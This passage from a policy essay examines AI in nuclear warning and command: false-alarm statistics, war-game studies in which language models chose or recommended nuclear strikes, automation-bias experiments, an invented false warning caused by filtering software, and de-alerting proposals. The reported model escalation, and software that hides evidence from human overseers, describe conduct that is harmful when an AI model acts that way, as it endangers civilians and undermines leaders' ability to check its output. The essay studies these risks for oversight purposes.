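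The 91 percent figure for a crisis is probably too high for a learned system, because it holds only if false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in a quiet week. If unusual military activity made them ten times as common, only about half of all alarms would be correct.

A similar problem affects the confidence scores that many AI systems produce. Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, and it reports a 99 percent probability of attack. If its scores are accurate for data like those, the evidence is 99 times as likely to appear in an attack as in a non-attack. If the probability of an attack was one in a million before the evidence arrived, the evidence raises it to about one in 10,000. Engineers can correct for this, but they have to choose the starting probability themselves, without data from which to calculate it.

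In a real warning, officers also have more information than a yes or no. They know how many missiles are reported, where they appear to come from and what is happening in the world. Stanislav Petrov was doing an informal version of this calculation when he doubted that anyone would start a war with five missiles.

### War games with language models

The calculation so far concerns detection, but language models are more likely to be used in nuclear command for decision support. Researchers have put them in simulated crises to test how they might behave in that role.

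Most later studies refer back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model ran eight fictional countries, which chose among 27 actions over 14 turns. The researchers tested five models, all now obsolete, in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. No model significantly reduced tensions during a simulation, and some runs escalated suddenly with no pattern that the researchers could predict. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and about 7 percent for a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once explained a strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it."

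The King's College London study that Peters cited is Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and 76 percent reached threats of a strategic strike. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 had picked a less extreme move, which was escalated to all-out war by a rule that imitates accidents by randomly escalating some moves.

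Payne's rules reward escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gains territory, and a big enough lead wins the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, which Payne finds "somewhat alarming", but under these rules a side that conceded would normally have lost territory. The more useful result is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate. Still, testers who had tried only the open-ended games would have approved GPT-5.2 as the restrained model.

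League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result in a game about a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue. When the AI players could set their own goals and describe their moves freely, the countries avoided war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, may cause the escalation. Another possible explanation is that models learn to escalate from strategic literature, which covers coercion far more than backing down. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and acknowledge that they cannot tell which explanation is right.

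Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, used multiple-choice questions instead of the game format, which let them test on a much larger scale. The researchers, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, put 151 scenarios to eight models. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers. On average, the models recommended a threat or use in 31 percent of answers when North Korea was the country seeking advice, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

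The models often contradicted themselves. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Part of this inconsistency comes from a standard setting that adds randomness to a model's choice of words. Operators could turn the randomness down and get the same answer nearly every time, but that would hide the model's uncertainty without resolving it. Consistency also doesn't show that a model is restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions and recommended nuclear use most often.

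Rivera and colleagues mention that Scale AI has worked on military decision systems for the US government. The company therefore has a commercial interest in the subject, although these results do little to promote such systems. *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), Scale AI's 3 December announcement of the benchmark, repeats the company's view that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

Touchent's experiment was the most artificial. Nine models each made a single decision in what the prompt presented as a board game. Launching always won, the enemy could not retaliate, and the prompt did not mention civilians. Four of the models launched in at least 83 percent of runs under every condition. The Claude models launched much less often in Japanese than in English, a difference that testing only in English would have missed. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, never launched in Japanese when its side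 was already winning.

| Study | Size | Nuclear results | What the set-up cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 150 simulations | 0 to 0.2% of actions; about 7% for the model without safety training | How models behave with other prompts or in a less simplified world |
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Tactical use in 95% of games | Whether models would escalate if it did not win territory |
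| League and Dawson | 3 versions, a few runs each | None in war until one side had an objective | Which difference from Payne's game mattered |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers | Threat or use in 8 to 23% of escalation answers; use below 2% | Whether experts would answer differently; how models behave in a longer exchange |
| Touchent | 9 models, 30 runs per condition | Launch in 0 to 100% of runs | What models do when a launch has a cost |

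Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues' questions, used tactical weapons in 17 or 100 percent of Payne's games, depending on the deadline, and launched in 93 to 100 percent of Touchent's runs. These figures are not directly comparable, because a game involves many decisions and a multiple-choice question only one. But such large differences suggest that the rates depend on the set-up at least as much as on the model, and none of them would be a sensible estimate for a real decision-support tool.

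The more solid finding is that details such as the language, the deadline or asking again can change the advice, which is a reliability problem whichever answer is right. Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, sensibly argues that researchers should use open-ended war games to expose failures in AI advisers, but should not treat a good result as proof that the adviser is safe. The models in these studies are at least a generation behind those on sale in December 2026. Newer models may do better, but they would have to be tested.

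### Better than the system it replaces?

Supporters of AI can fairly object that no existing warning system would pass these tests either. Nobody has tested NORAD's human crews over three million trials. Human analysts get tired and frightened, the old software has faults too, and rejecting a better system because it isn't perfect would be odd. Rautenbach makes part of this argument himself. In *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Hruby and Miller (2021) judged that AI for communications and decision support was relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, though they wanted more technical research first. They ruled out automated retaliation.

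The objection changes the question from whether AI is reliable enough to whether it is more reliable than the present arrangement, and hardly anyone has published evidence on that. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with their models' answers, and list that comparison as future work. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That study tested older models on advice in a war game without nuclear options. A comparison on missile warning itself would have to be done inside the warning centres, because only they have the data.

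A fair trial would run the AI system alongside the existing one on the same live data for several years, without showing its output to the officers on duty. An independent team would add simulated attacks and disguised versions of events that caused past false alarms, such as the rising moon, sunlight on clouds and a failing chip, without telling the developers or the officers when. The officers would work their normal night shifts, under the time limits of a real alert. The team would count both missed attacks and false alarms, because a system can reduce one by accepting more of the other. It would also record whether both systems made mistakes on the same events. An AI system that is slightly less accurate than the officers but makes different mistakes could be more useful as a second check than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes they do.

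Such a trial could settle some questions fairly quickly. If officers now misidentify one launch in a hundred, 300 launches without an error would be good evidence that the AI system does better, and real missile tests and space launches could supply that many within a few years. But if the existing system raises a serious false alarm only once in 10,000 daily assessments, it would take 30,000 assessments without one, or 82 years, to show that the AI system is any better. The trial would also need a third arm in which officers see the AI system's output and decide how to use it, because officers and the system together may do worse than either would alone.

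## Can a human in the loop catch the system's errors?

A human check makes a warning system less reliable when officers accept the software's mistakes and overrule its correct answers. Governments that promise human control are assuming that this will seldom happen. Nearly every nuclear-armed state with a public position on AI says that a person will decide whether to launch, but software may already have chosen the data that person sees, ranked the threats, drafted the options and determined how quickly the process moves. A president can have the final say over a launch without being able to find out that the attack warning is false.

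### A false warning, minute by minute

This case is invented, but its timing comes from Bruce Blair's account of a hypothetical Russian attack on the United States. During a tense week, a gas pipeline explodes near a missile field in western Russia and sends up several columns of flame. Broken clouds drift across the fire, so from orbit the hot spots flicker and seem to move.

At minute one, a machine-learning model sorts the infrared detections. It is designed to discard heat that doesn't come from missiles, such as factory flares and wildfires, so it removes the steady glow that the satellites have recorded for the past 20 minutes. It keeps five flickering spots and joins them into tracks, which the analyst on duty sees as five rising plumes. The analyst doesn't see the best evidence against an attack, that the heat began 20 minutes ago and hasn't moved, because the model discarded that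 data.

By minute four, the warning team has to report its confidence. A second program gives the event a threat score of 94 percent, partly because Russia is holding a military exercise. A language model then summarises the night's intelligence. It has the score as an input, so it puts the exercise at the top and a local news report of a pipeline fire near the bottom. The display, score and summary all depend on the first model's mistake, but they agree and look like three separate pieces of evidence, so the team reports high confidence.

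At about minute nine, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president. Planning software has drafted three options for retaliatory strikes of different sizes, with an estimate of how many land-based missiles the country will lose if the president waits. The planners had asked the software how to respond to an attack, so none of its options allows for the possibility that no attack is under way.

Ground radars should pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, but they detect nothing. The software that merges the feeds was trained on simulated attacks in which the enemy jams the radars, so it labels the missing tracks as probable jamming and leaves the score at 94 percent. A countdown shows that the president has until minute 17 to decide.

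People approved every step, and at each one somebody could have noticed the error, given the right information.

| Minute | Who could notice | What they would need from outside the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Satellite analyst | Unfiltered images from the past half hour, or the view from a second satellite at another angle |
| 4 | Head of the warning team | A record of which conclusions depend on which data, and intelligence reports that no model has ranked |
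| 9–10 | President or adviser | Word from someone who has checked the original data, and an option that assumes the warning is false |
| 10–15 | Radar crew | A direct line to the conference, and the authority to report an empty sky as evidence against an attack |

Adding people helps only if they look at different things. Suppose three people in the chain would each miss a given error one time in five. If each checks separate evidence, all three will miss it less than once in 100 cases (0.2³ = 0.008). If the second and third only read what the first has passed on, the chance that all three miss it stays close to one in five.

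The number of options can also overwhelm the person choosing. RealClearWire (2025) describes DASH 2, a US Air Force exercise in managing air battles, in which machines made recommendations 16 times faster than people. Two companies' software produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, or about 300 each. Nobody can read 300 plans in a crisis, so a commander would choose among the few the software ranked highest.

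### How often do people follow wrong advice?

Automation bias can make someone act on a wrong output, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Researchers have mostly measured the first kind of error.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft-recognition task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

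Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those with perfect practice scores.

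Switching answers can be a sign of automation bias, but it can also mean that someone has corrected a mistake, which is what an adviser is for. The fall in switching at the expert end also rests on few people, because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.3 on a scale that runs to 1. The result suggests that a short introduction to AI could make an officer more trusting of it than no introduction would, but the differences are modest.

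Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are low partly because the advice was right in many of the trials. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

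Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including lessons on AI, may explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' greater skill at the task could also explain it, since they got 77 percent of practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the public. Timing is another possible explanation, because the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but neither predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets.

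The cadets also switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 percent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 percent), while the public made almost no distinction. The cadets' behaviour is sensible if the description is accurate. But a developer would struggle to show that a system is reliable enough for nuclear warning, so officers who trust the words "extensively tested" could be misled.

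The cadets had a guide to check against, but *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested people who had none. In the first experiment, 135 participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot, introduced as fallible, agreed or disagreed with them at random and stressed that the final decision was theirs.

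Participants' first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy in those trials fell to 53.8 percent, little better than chance. When the robot agreed, they became more confident, even though its agreement carried no information about the right answer. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, participants again reversed their answers in most cases of disagreement.

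The tasks differ too much to compare the percentages directly. For example, the robot talked and gestured, and the drone operators were working from a fading memory. But the results fit the idea that people resist bad advice better when they can still look at the evidence. An analyst who sees only the plumes a model has kept is more like the drone operators than the cadets.

A more accurate system can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A missile-warning crew might work with a good AI system for years before it made a serious mistake, and would be badly prepared when it did. No published experiment appears to have tested such crews, or the officials who would advise a president.

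### Rejecting correct advice

People can also distrust a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

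The West Point study probably overstates how often people rejected correct AI advice, which makes distrust look far more common than excessive trust. It reports such rejections in 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, but Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only when a participant switched answers. Participants whose first answer was already right had no reason to switch, so they were probably counted as rejecting the advice. The totals support this reading, because the advice was right in only about half the trials, and rejections in 45 percent of all trials would otherwise mean that people turned down about nine in ten correct recommendations. The study is therefore little help in judging how common distrust is, or whether cadets were any less prone to it than the public.

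Distrusting a nuclear warning system is the safer choice only when the system reports an attack, as Stanislav Petrov's satellites did when he rightly doubted them. If the software correctly identifies five hot spots as a pipeline fire, and frightened officers overrule it because Russia is holding an exercise, their distrust makes a war more likely.

### The RAND war game

Even a well-informed person can lose control if events move too fast. RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the researcher Yuna Wong, describes a war game she and her colleagues ran to see whether machine-speed decisions would produce machine-speed escalation. In their scenario, China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and everyone has AI and autonomous weapons. The researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone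 caring much. But the fighting in the game killed people, and Wong said the game was different after the first deaths.

RAND reported that in a wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody had intended. It also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding rivals' signals, particularly signals that they want to de-escalate. Players changed how autonomous their systems were to show resolve. This gives leaders a reason to loosen human control as a crisis worsens, which is when they most need it.

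The game was an exploratory exercise about a conventional crisis, and machines in a war game behave as its designers and players imagine they would. Another game, the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), had nearly the opposite result. A human team and an AI team each played the US National Security Council in a crisis over Taiwan. The humans kept escalating, while the AI team played defensively and tried to limit the confrontation. Neither game shows whether people or machines are more aggressive. RAND's warning about speed is easier to accept because it doesn't depend on a machine being hostile.

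In September 2026, War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, asked whether putting people into machine-speed systems might stop those systems from working properly. This is a serious worry for defence against a drone swarm, but less so for a nuclear launch decision, because faster software does not make incoming missiles arrive sooner.

### AI outside nuclear command

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's first large AI programme, and later its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) argues that keeping AI out of NC3 would not keep it out of nuclear decisions. The following example isn't his, but it is the kind he has in mind. A vision model in a conventional surveillance system labels some vehicles as missile launchers. An intelligence officer uses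 the label in an assessment, a language model condenses the assessment for a planning staff, and a nuclear adviser reads the summary. The adviser may not know that AI was involved.

Small errors could grow along the way, he argues, and automation bias would make people less likely to stop them. He wants officials to map these paths and to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would be easy to implement and would help the officer in the invented case, who didn't know that the summary depended on the score. But it will become less useful as AI becomes routine, because readers can't use a label that appears on every document to decide which one to doubt.

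In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This seems to conflict with General Cotton's statements about AI-enabled decision support, unless such tools count as indirect. Shanahan's main argument doesn't depend on his observation, because he thinks AI in adjacent systems is "all but certain".

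Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, had made a similar argument about hacking. They noted that systems serving both conventional and nuclear forces often get less security scrutiny because nobody thinks of them as nuclear. They admitted that it is not always easy to trace a path from one compromised peripheral system to an unauthorised launch. The same is true of Shanahan's chain, which human analysts could break at several points. His argument is stronger for the weeks before a launch decision, when many small assessments shape what leaders believe about an enemy.

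The Nuclear Threat Initiative's science advisers similarly worried that a human in the loop might be "necessary but insufficient", because AI and other new technologies can make the information that people rely on less trustworthy. That concern prompted Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) to interview 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*. The phrase was the study's starting point, not a conclusion the experts agreed on, and the report presents a range of views without claiming a consensus.

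Several interviewees feared that an adversary could attack a president's sources of information, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". The adversary might fake audio of a trusted adviser, corrupt data or run a campaign to make the president doubt the loyalty of the armed forces. One interviewee warned that a president could be misled even without an adversary, because a language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing in seconds and the president may take the polish as a sign that experienced staff have weighed every sentence. Interviewees also saw benefits, including more reliable warning of attacks. The interviews help identify ways human control could fail, but not how likely each one is.

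### What makes human control "meaningful"?

Diplomats often add "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude cases like the pipeline fire, in which people approve everything without checking it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and governments and scholars disagree on what it requires.

At its weakest, "a human in the loop" means that a person makes the final choice, as the president does in the invented case. It can also mean that a person can stop the process, as in China's call for humans to be able to suspend a weapon system at any time. This adds protection while officers are assessing a warning, but none after launch, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

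A more demanding standard is that the person has enough time, understanding and independent evidence to stand a good chance of noticing an error. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, doubts that this will always be possible. If AI works faster than people can keep up with, or seems to know more than they do, operators may become "mere observers" and meaningful control may become impractical. Slowing down is not enough either. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, points out that when a machine cannot explain its decisions, people can only follow them, even when there is no hurry.

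Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations of an AI system's output increased misplaced trust when they were too simple or too demanding, especially among people who knew little about AI. Designs that made users check the output themselves worked better. This favours giving analysts at a warning centre the original images rather than a paragraph explaining the model's confidence.

An advantage of the demanding standard is that a government could test whether staff meet it, by feeding false warnings into exercises and counting how many they catch. It would then have to choose a pass mark, and no government has said what error rate it would accept. Even the West Point cadets, with a guide in front of them, followed wrong advice about one time in 12.

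### The case for the pledge

The pledge is still worthwhile because it rules out the most dangerous design, in which a computer launches nuclear weapons and nobody can refuse. Shanahan considers automated launch one of the gravest risks but also "relatively easy to proscribe", because officials can at least describe what they are banning. If Schwartz and Horowitz are right that automated launch can make nuclear threats more credible, states that renounce it give up a real advantage.

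The pledge is also simple enough for rivals to accept. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden were able to agree on one sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they would probably not have agreed on how analysts should view infrared images. Broader promises have had mixed success. According to Shanahan, the original draft of an American declaration on military AI covered all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons. Saltini notes that the nonbinding document from a 2024 international summit on military AI did include similar wording. A narrow promise that many governments make may do more good than a thorough one that they reject, as long as they don't treat it as a reason to stop there.

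Defenders can also argue that no leader would start a nuclear war on a machine's advice against their own judgement, and some evidence supports this. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about trusting algorithms as the stakes rise. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, the robot had more difficulty changing the minds of people who had identified civilians than of people who had identified enemies, which suggests a reluctance to kill on its advice. But those who had identified civilians still often deferred to the robot, even though the task began with a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The stakes were imaginary, however, and a president would also have human advisers.

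The argument for a human in the loop is most convincing when a leader can judge the situation independently of the machine. No president can tell a missile plume from a burning pipeline, but one who has spoken to Moscow that morning may have good reason to think an attack absurd. Petrov relied on this kind of judgement. It offers less protection if the president's view of Moscow comes from weeks of briefings that the same kind of software selected and summarised.

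## Would giving leaders more time to decide reduce the risk?

If leaders wait, they can find out that a warning of a missile attack was false. In the pipeline example, no warheads land at minute 30, and the president no longer needs software to explain the hot spots. Because Rautenbach expected governments to use AI before it was reliable, he proposed changing policy to give leaders more time, either by abandoning launch on warning or by de-alerting silo-based missiles. Leaders would then not have to act within minutes on software output that could be wrong.

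Extra time also lets people look for evidence that no model has filtered. Analysts can retrieve the images that the first program discarded, and the president can telephone Moscow. But extra time will not expose every error. If weeks of AI-assisted briefings have convinced a president that Russia is preparing to attack, another hour is unlikely to help. If a nuclear bomb has really exploded in an American city and the software identifies the wrong country as the attacker, waiting half an hour will not reveal whose bomb it was.

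### Five ways to slow a launch

Governments could end launch on warning without changing their missiles. In the United States, the president would remove the options for firing before impact from the war plans, and crews would stop rehearsing them. The deadline at about minute 17 in Blair's timeline would disappear, and a false alarm would become clear about ten minutes later, when no warheads arrived. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, argues that the risk of accidental war would fall by about half if one side did this, and that the risk from false warnings would fall to zero if both did. That is too optimistic, because the missiles could still launch, and a president who saw hundreds of incoming missiles on a screen could abandon the policy immediately.

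De-alerting physically delays a launch. Every Minuteman silo has a safety switch that protects maintenance workers. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016) explains that turning the switch stops a launch command from igniting the missile's first-stage motor, while the launch crew several miles away can still monitor the missile. George H. W. Bush used this method in 1991 to take 450 older missiles off alert, which took two days at most. To put the missiles back on alert, crews have to visit every silo again. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) cites a 1994 STRATCOM estimate that this would take about four days for the 580 missiles of the time, while Blair thought half a day might be enough for 450. Storing the warheads elsewhere would take longer to reverse. In 2012 a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former head of STRATCOM, wanted leaders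 to have 24 to 72 hours.

With the switches in the safe position, even a president who believed a false alarm could not fire the silo missiles before the mistake came to light. The switches would also block a forged or corrupted launch order, so they guard against some faults in communications software as well as warning software. They don't affect the submarines, which can fire within about 15 minutes of an order. The Union of Concerned Scientists would leave the submarines on alert because, it argues, leaders feel no pressure to launch weapons the enemy cannot destroy. De-alerting the silos therefore removes the main reason for haste, but a president could still mistakenly order a quick launch from submarines.

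Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, proposed in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (2006) that the United States and Russia keep their whole arsenals off alert most of the time, without inspections and perhaps without announcing it. Each would sometimes return its forces to alert in secret, so that an enemy could never tell when they were unready. He left the engineering to people with access to classified details, so it is unclear how much time the measure would add. *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* (Podvig, 2005) gives the example of submarines that patrol too far away to hit their targets. The policy would limit the harm from a software error in calm periods. It would offer less protection in a crisis, when errors are more likely and governments would probably put their forces back on alert.

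No first use is a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. By itself it doesn't give leaders more time to decide, because a leader who fires on a false alarm believes the enemy has already fired. It guards against a different AI error, in which software forecasts an enemy attack that hasn't begun and planners recommend striking first. A government that kept its promise would reject that advice, however likely the attack seemed.

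Retiring the silo-based missiles would be the most lasting change, since there would be none left to put back on alert. The United States would rely on submarines and bombers. The president would no longer face a known deadline for launching about 400 missiles before they were destroyed, but might still fear losing the government or the means of sending an order. An AI system that wrongly reported an attack on Washington could therefore still create pressure to decide quickly.

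### What a model of false alarms suggests

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) is the most detailed public attempt to measure the benefit of such changes, though it predates modern AI. It models the steps by which a false alarm could lead the United States or Russia to launch. An alarm has to occur, officers have to take it seriously enough to brief the leader, and the leader has to order a launch before time runs out.

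The model's figures for the number of alarms came from American records from 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to check signals from a single type of sensor, and either none or two a year about more serious threats. Another input was the assumption that a crisis on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis would most likely occur once in 50 years and last 13 to 30 days. Because many of the inputs were uncertain, the model was run 10,000 times with different values.

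If leaders might launch on a false alarm in calm periods as well as in crises, the estimated risk of inadvertent war averages about 2 percent a year, with a median of 0.9 percent. If they would believe an alarm only in a crisis, the average is about 1 percent and the median 0.3 percent. Both estimates are very uncertain, with 90 percent ranges of 0.02 to 7 percent and 0.001 to 5 percent, respectively.

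About half of the average risk arises in calm periods and the other half in crises, which on the model's assumptions take up only about half a day per year on average. A day of crisis must therefore be several hundred times as dangerous as a day of calm. Nearly all false alarms occur in calm periods, because those make up nearly all the time, so it is wrong to report that half of all false alarms occur then, as is sometimes done. Podvig's policy would remove up to half of the modelled risk if forces went back on alert in every crisis, and more if they did not.

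Barrett and colleagues tested a weaker version of his proposal, in which forces are off alert half the time regardless of tension. They also tested an idea from RAND researchers to keep missile submarines farther from the other country's coast so that their missiles take longer to arrive.

| Change | Median yearly risk, calm and crisis | Median yearly risk, crisis only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.3% |
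| One country off alert half the time | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Both countries off alert half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| One country moves its submarines back | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Both countries move their submarines back | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The off-alert results are close to what Barrett and colleagues put in, since they assumed that no launch could follow a false alarm while a country was off alert. The submarine results are more informative, because they depend on how long people need to check an alarm. In the model, the chance that a routine alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is

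e^(−*w*/*y*),

where *w* is the time available and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that officers have seven minutes and need two on average. About 3 percent of alarms will then outlast the deadline. If they have 14 minutes, fewer than one in 1,000 will.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect opaque software could have. If officers need an average of four minutes to resolve an alarm because they can't see why the system raised it, 17 percent of alarms will still be unresolved after a seven-minute deadline. Doubling the deadline brings the figure back to 3 percent. The formula assumes that officers can eventually resolve any alarm, which may not be true if the software has deleted the evidence.

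When a country moves its submarines farther from a rival, the rival gets the extra time to decide. Podvig estimated that missiles from American submarines could reach Russian targets in about 15 minutes or less, while missiles from Russian submarines of the time would have needed about 25 minutes to reach the United States. Moving American patrols farther away could therefore protect Americans from a mistake by Russian software. But Russia would have to believe that the submarines had moved, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a country could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack.

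The comparisons deserve more trust than the absolute figures. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm, so the researchers had to estimate the chance of a launch from a handful of cases in which leaders held back. Their method gives an average of 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* such cases. They knew of only one occasion on which a leader explicitly considered an immediate nuclear response, in 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile. With a single case, the formula gives one in three, which seems far too high when tensions are low. Even with a 2 percent risk every year, there would be a 47 percent chance of getting through the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 without a nuclear war, so the absence of one doesn't refute the model.

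### The case for staying on alert

Silo-based missiles that cannot launch promptly may never launch, because Russia knows where they are and could destroy most of them in a first strike. But the Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the United States doesn't need them to retaliate. It cites a 2012 Pentagon study that found Russia could not gain a significant military advantage from a first strike, mainly because some American submarines are always at sea. The State Department said in 2015 that the submarines and the command system would survive a surprise attack. If so, Russia has the same reason not to attack whether or not the silos are on alert.

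Russia relies more on its land-based missiles, so this reply is weaker in its case. Cartwright and a retired Russian general, Vladimir Dvorkin, still thought it held for both countries. In *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), they urged both to give up launch on warning, and Common Dreams (2015) quotes their argument that both have forces designed to survive a first strike. Podvig was more doubtful. He calculated that if each side cut its alert force to 500 warheads, fewer Russian missiles would survive an American attack than before. A partial reduction would therefore leave Russia with the same incentive to launch quickly and enough warheads on alert for an accident. He preferred to take everything off alert.

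Supporters of silo missiles also value them as a "warhead sponge", because an attacker would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy them. This is a reason not to retire the missiles, but it is not a reason to avoid de-alerting them, since an attacker would still need to hit a silo whose missile was switched off.

The Obama administration's 2010 posture review, as quoted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, considered lower alert rates and concluded that they could give an enemy "the incentive to attack before 're-alerting' was complete". In a crisis, each side might see the other preparing its missiles and hurry to ready its own first. AI could make this race worse if image-recognition software misidentified ordinary maintenance trucks as crews sent to return missiles to alert.

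The Union of Concerned Scientists says that if the United States permanently removed prompt launch from its plans, it would have no reason to put its missiles back on alert, so no race to do so could occur. This is logical, but it relies on a frightened government keeping to a decision it could reverse by sending out the maintenance crews. Podvig proposes keeping alert status secret, so that neither side could identify a safe moment to attack and returning missiles to alert would not provoke anyone.

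Taking missiles off alert in secret also addresses the complaint that rivals could not verify the change. Podvig points out that a missile that can't launch by accident is safer whether or not anyone else knows about it. But secret de-alerting does not reassure a rival, who must plan as if every missile were ready. It may also be impractical for silos, since crews would have to drive to hundreds of known locations where commercial and military satellites could see them. Podvig admits that land-based missiles are the harder case. Barrett and colleagues recommend that each government regularly test whether outsiders can detect its alert level, because one country could learn to detect the other's first. Software that searches satellite images automatically makes that more likely than it was in 2013.

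Allies that depend on American protection might also lose confidence in it. Japan, for example, has asked whether the United States would answer a nuclear attack on Tokyo if doing so put American cities at risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that allies care whether Washington would retaliate, not how quickly, and that a range of Japanese officials it spoke to broadly supported taking American and Russian missiles off alert. The reasoning is persuasive, but the organisation was campaigning for the change, and those conversations took place before China's large build-up.

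Some officials would keep prompt launch simply because they think a president should have every option. General Lee Butler, who commanded American nuclear forces in the early 1990s, thought the option itself influenced the decision, because planners had built a system that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch". Decision-support software that learned from their plans, or from exercises based on them, could acquire the same bias.

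### If submarines became easier to find

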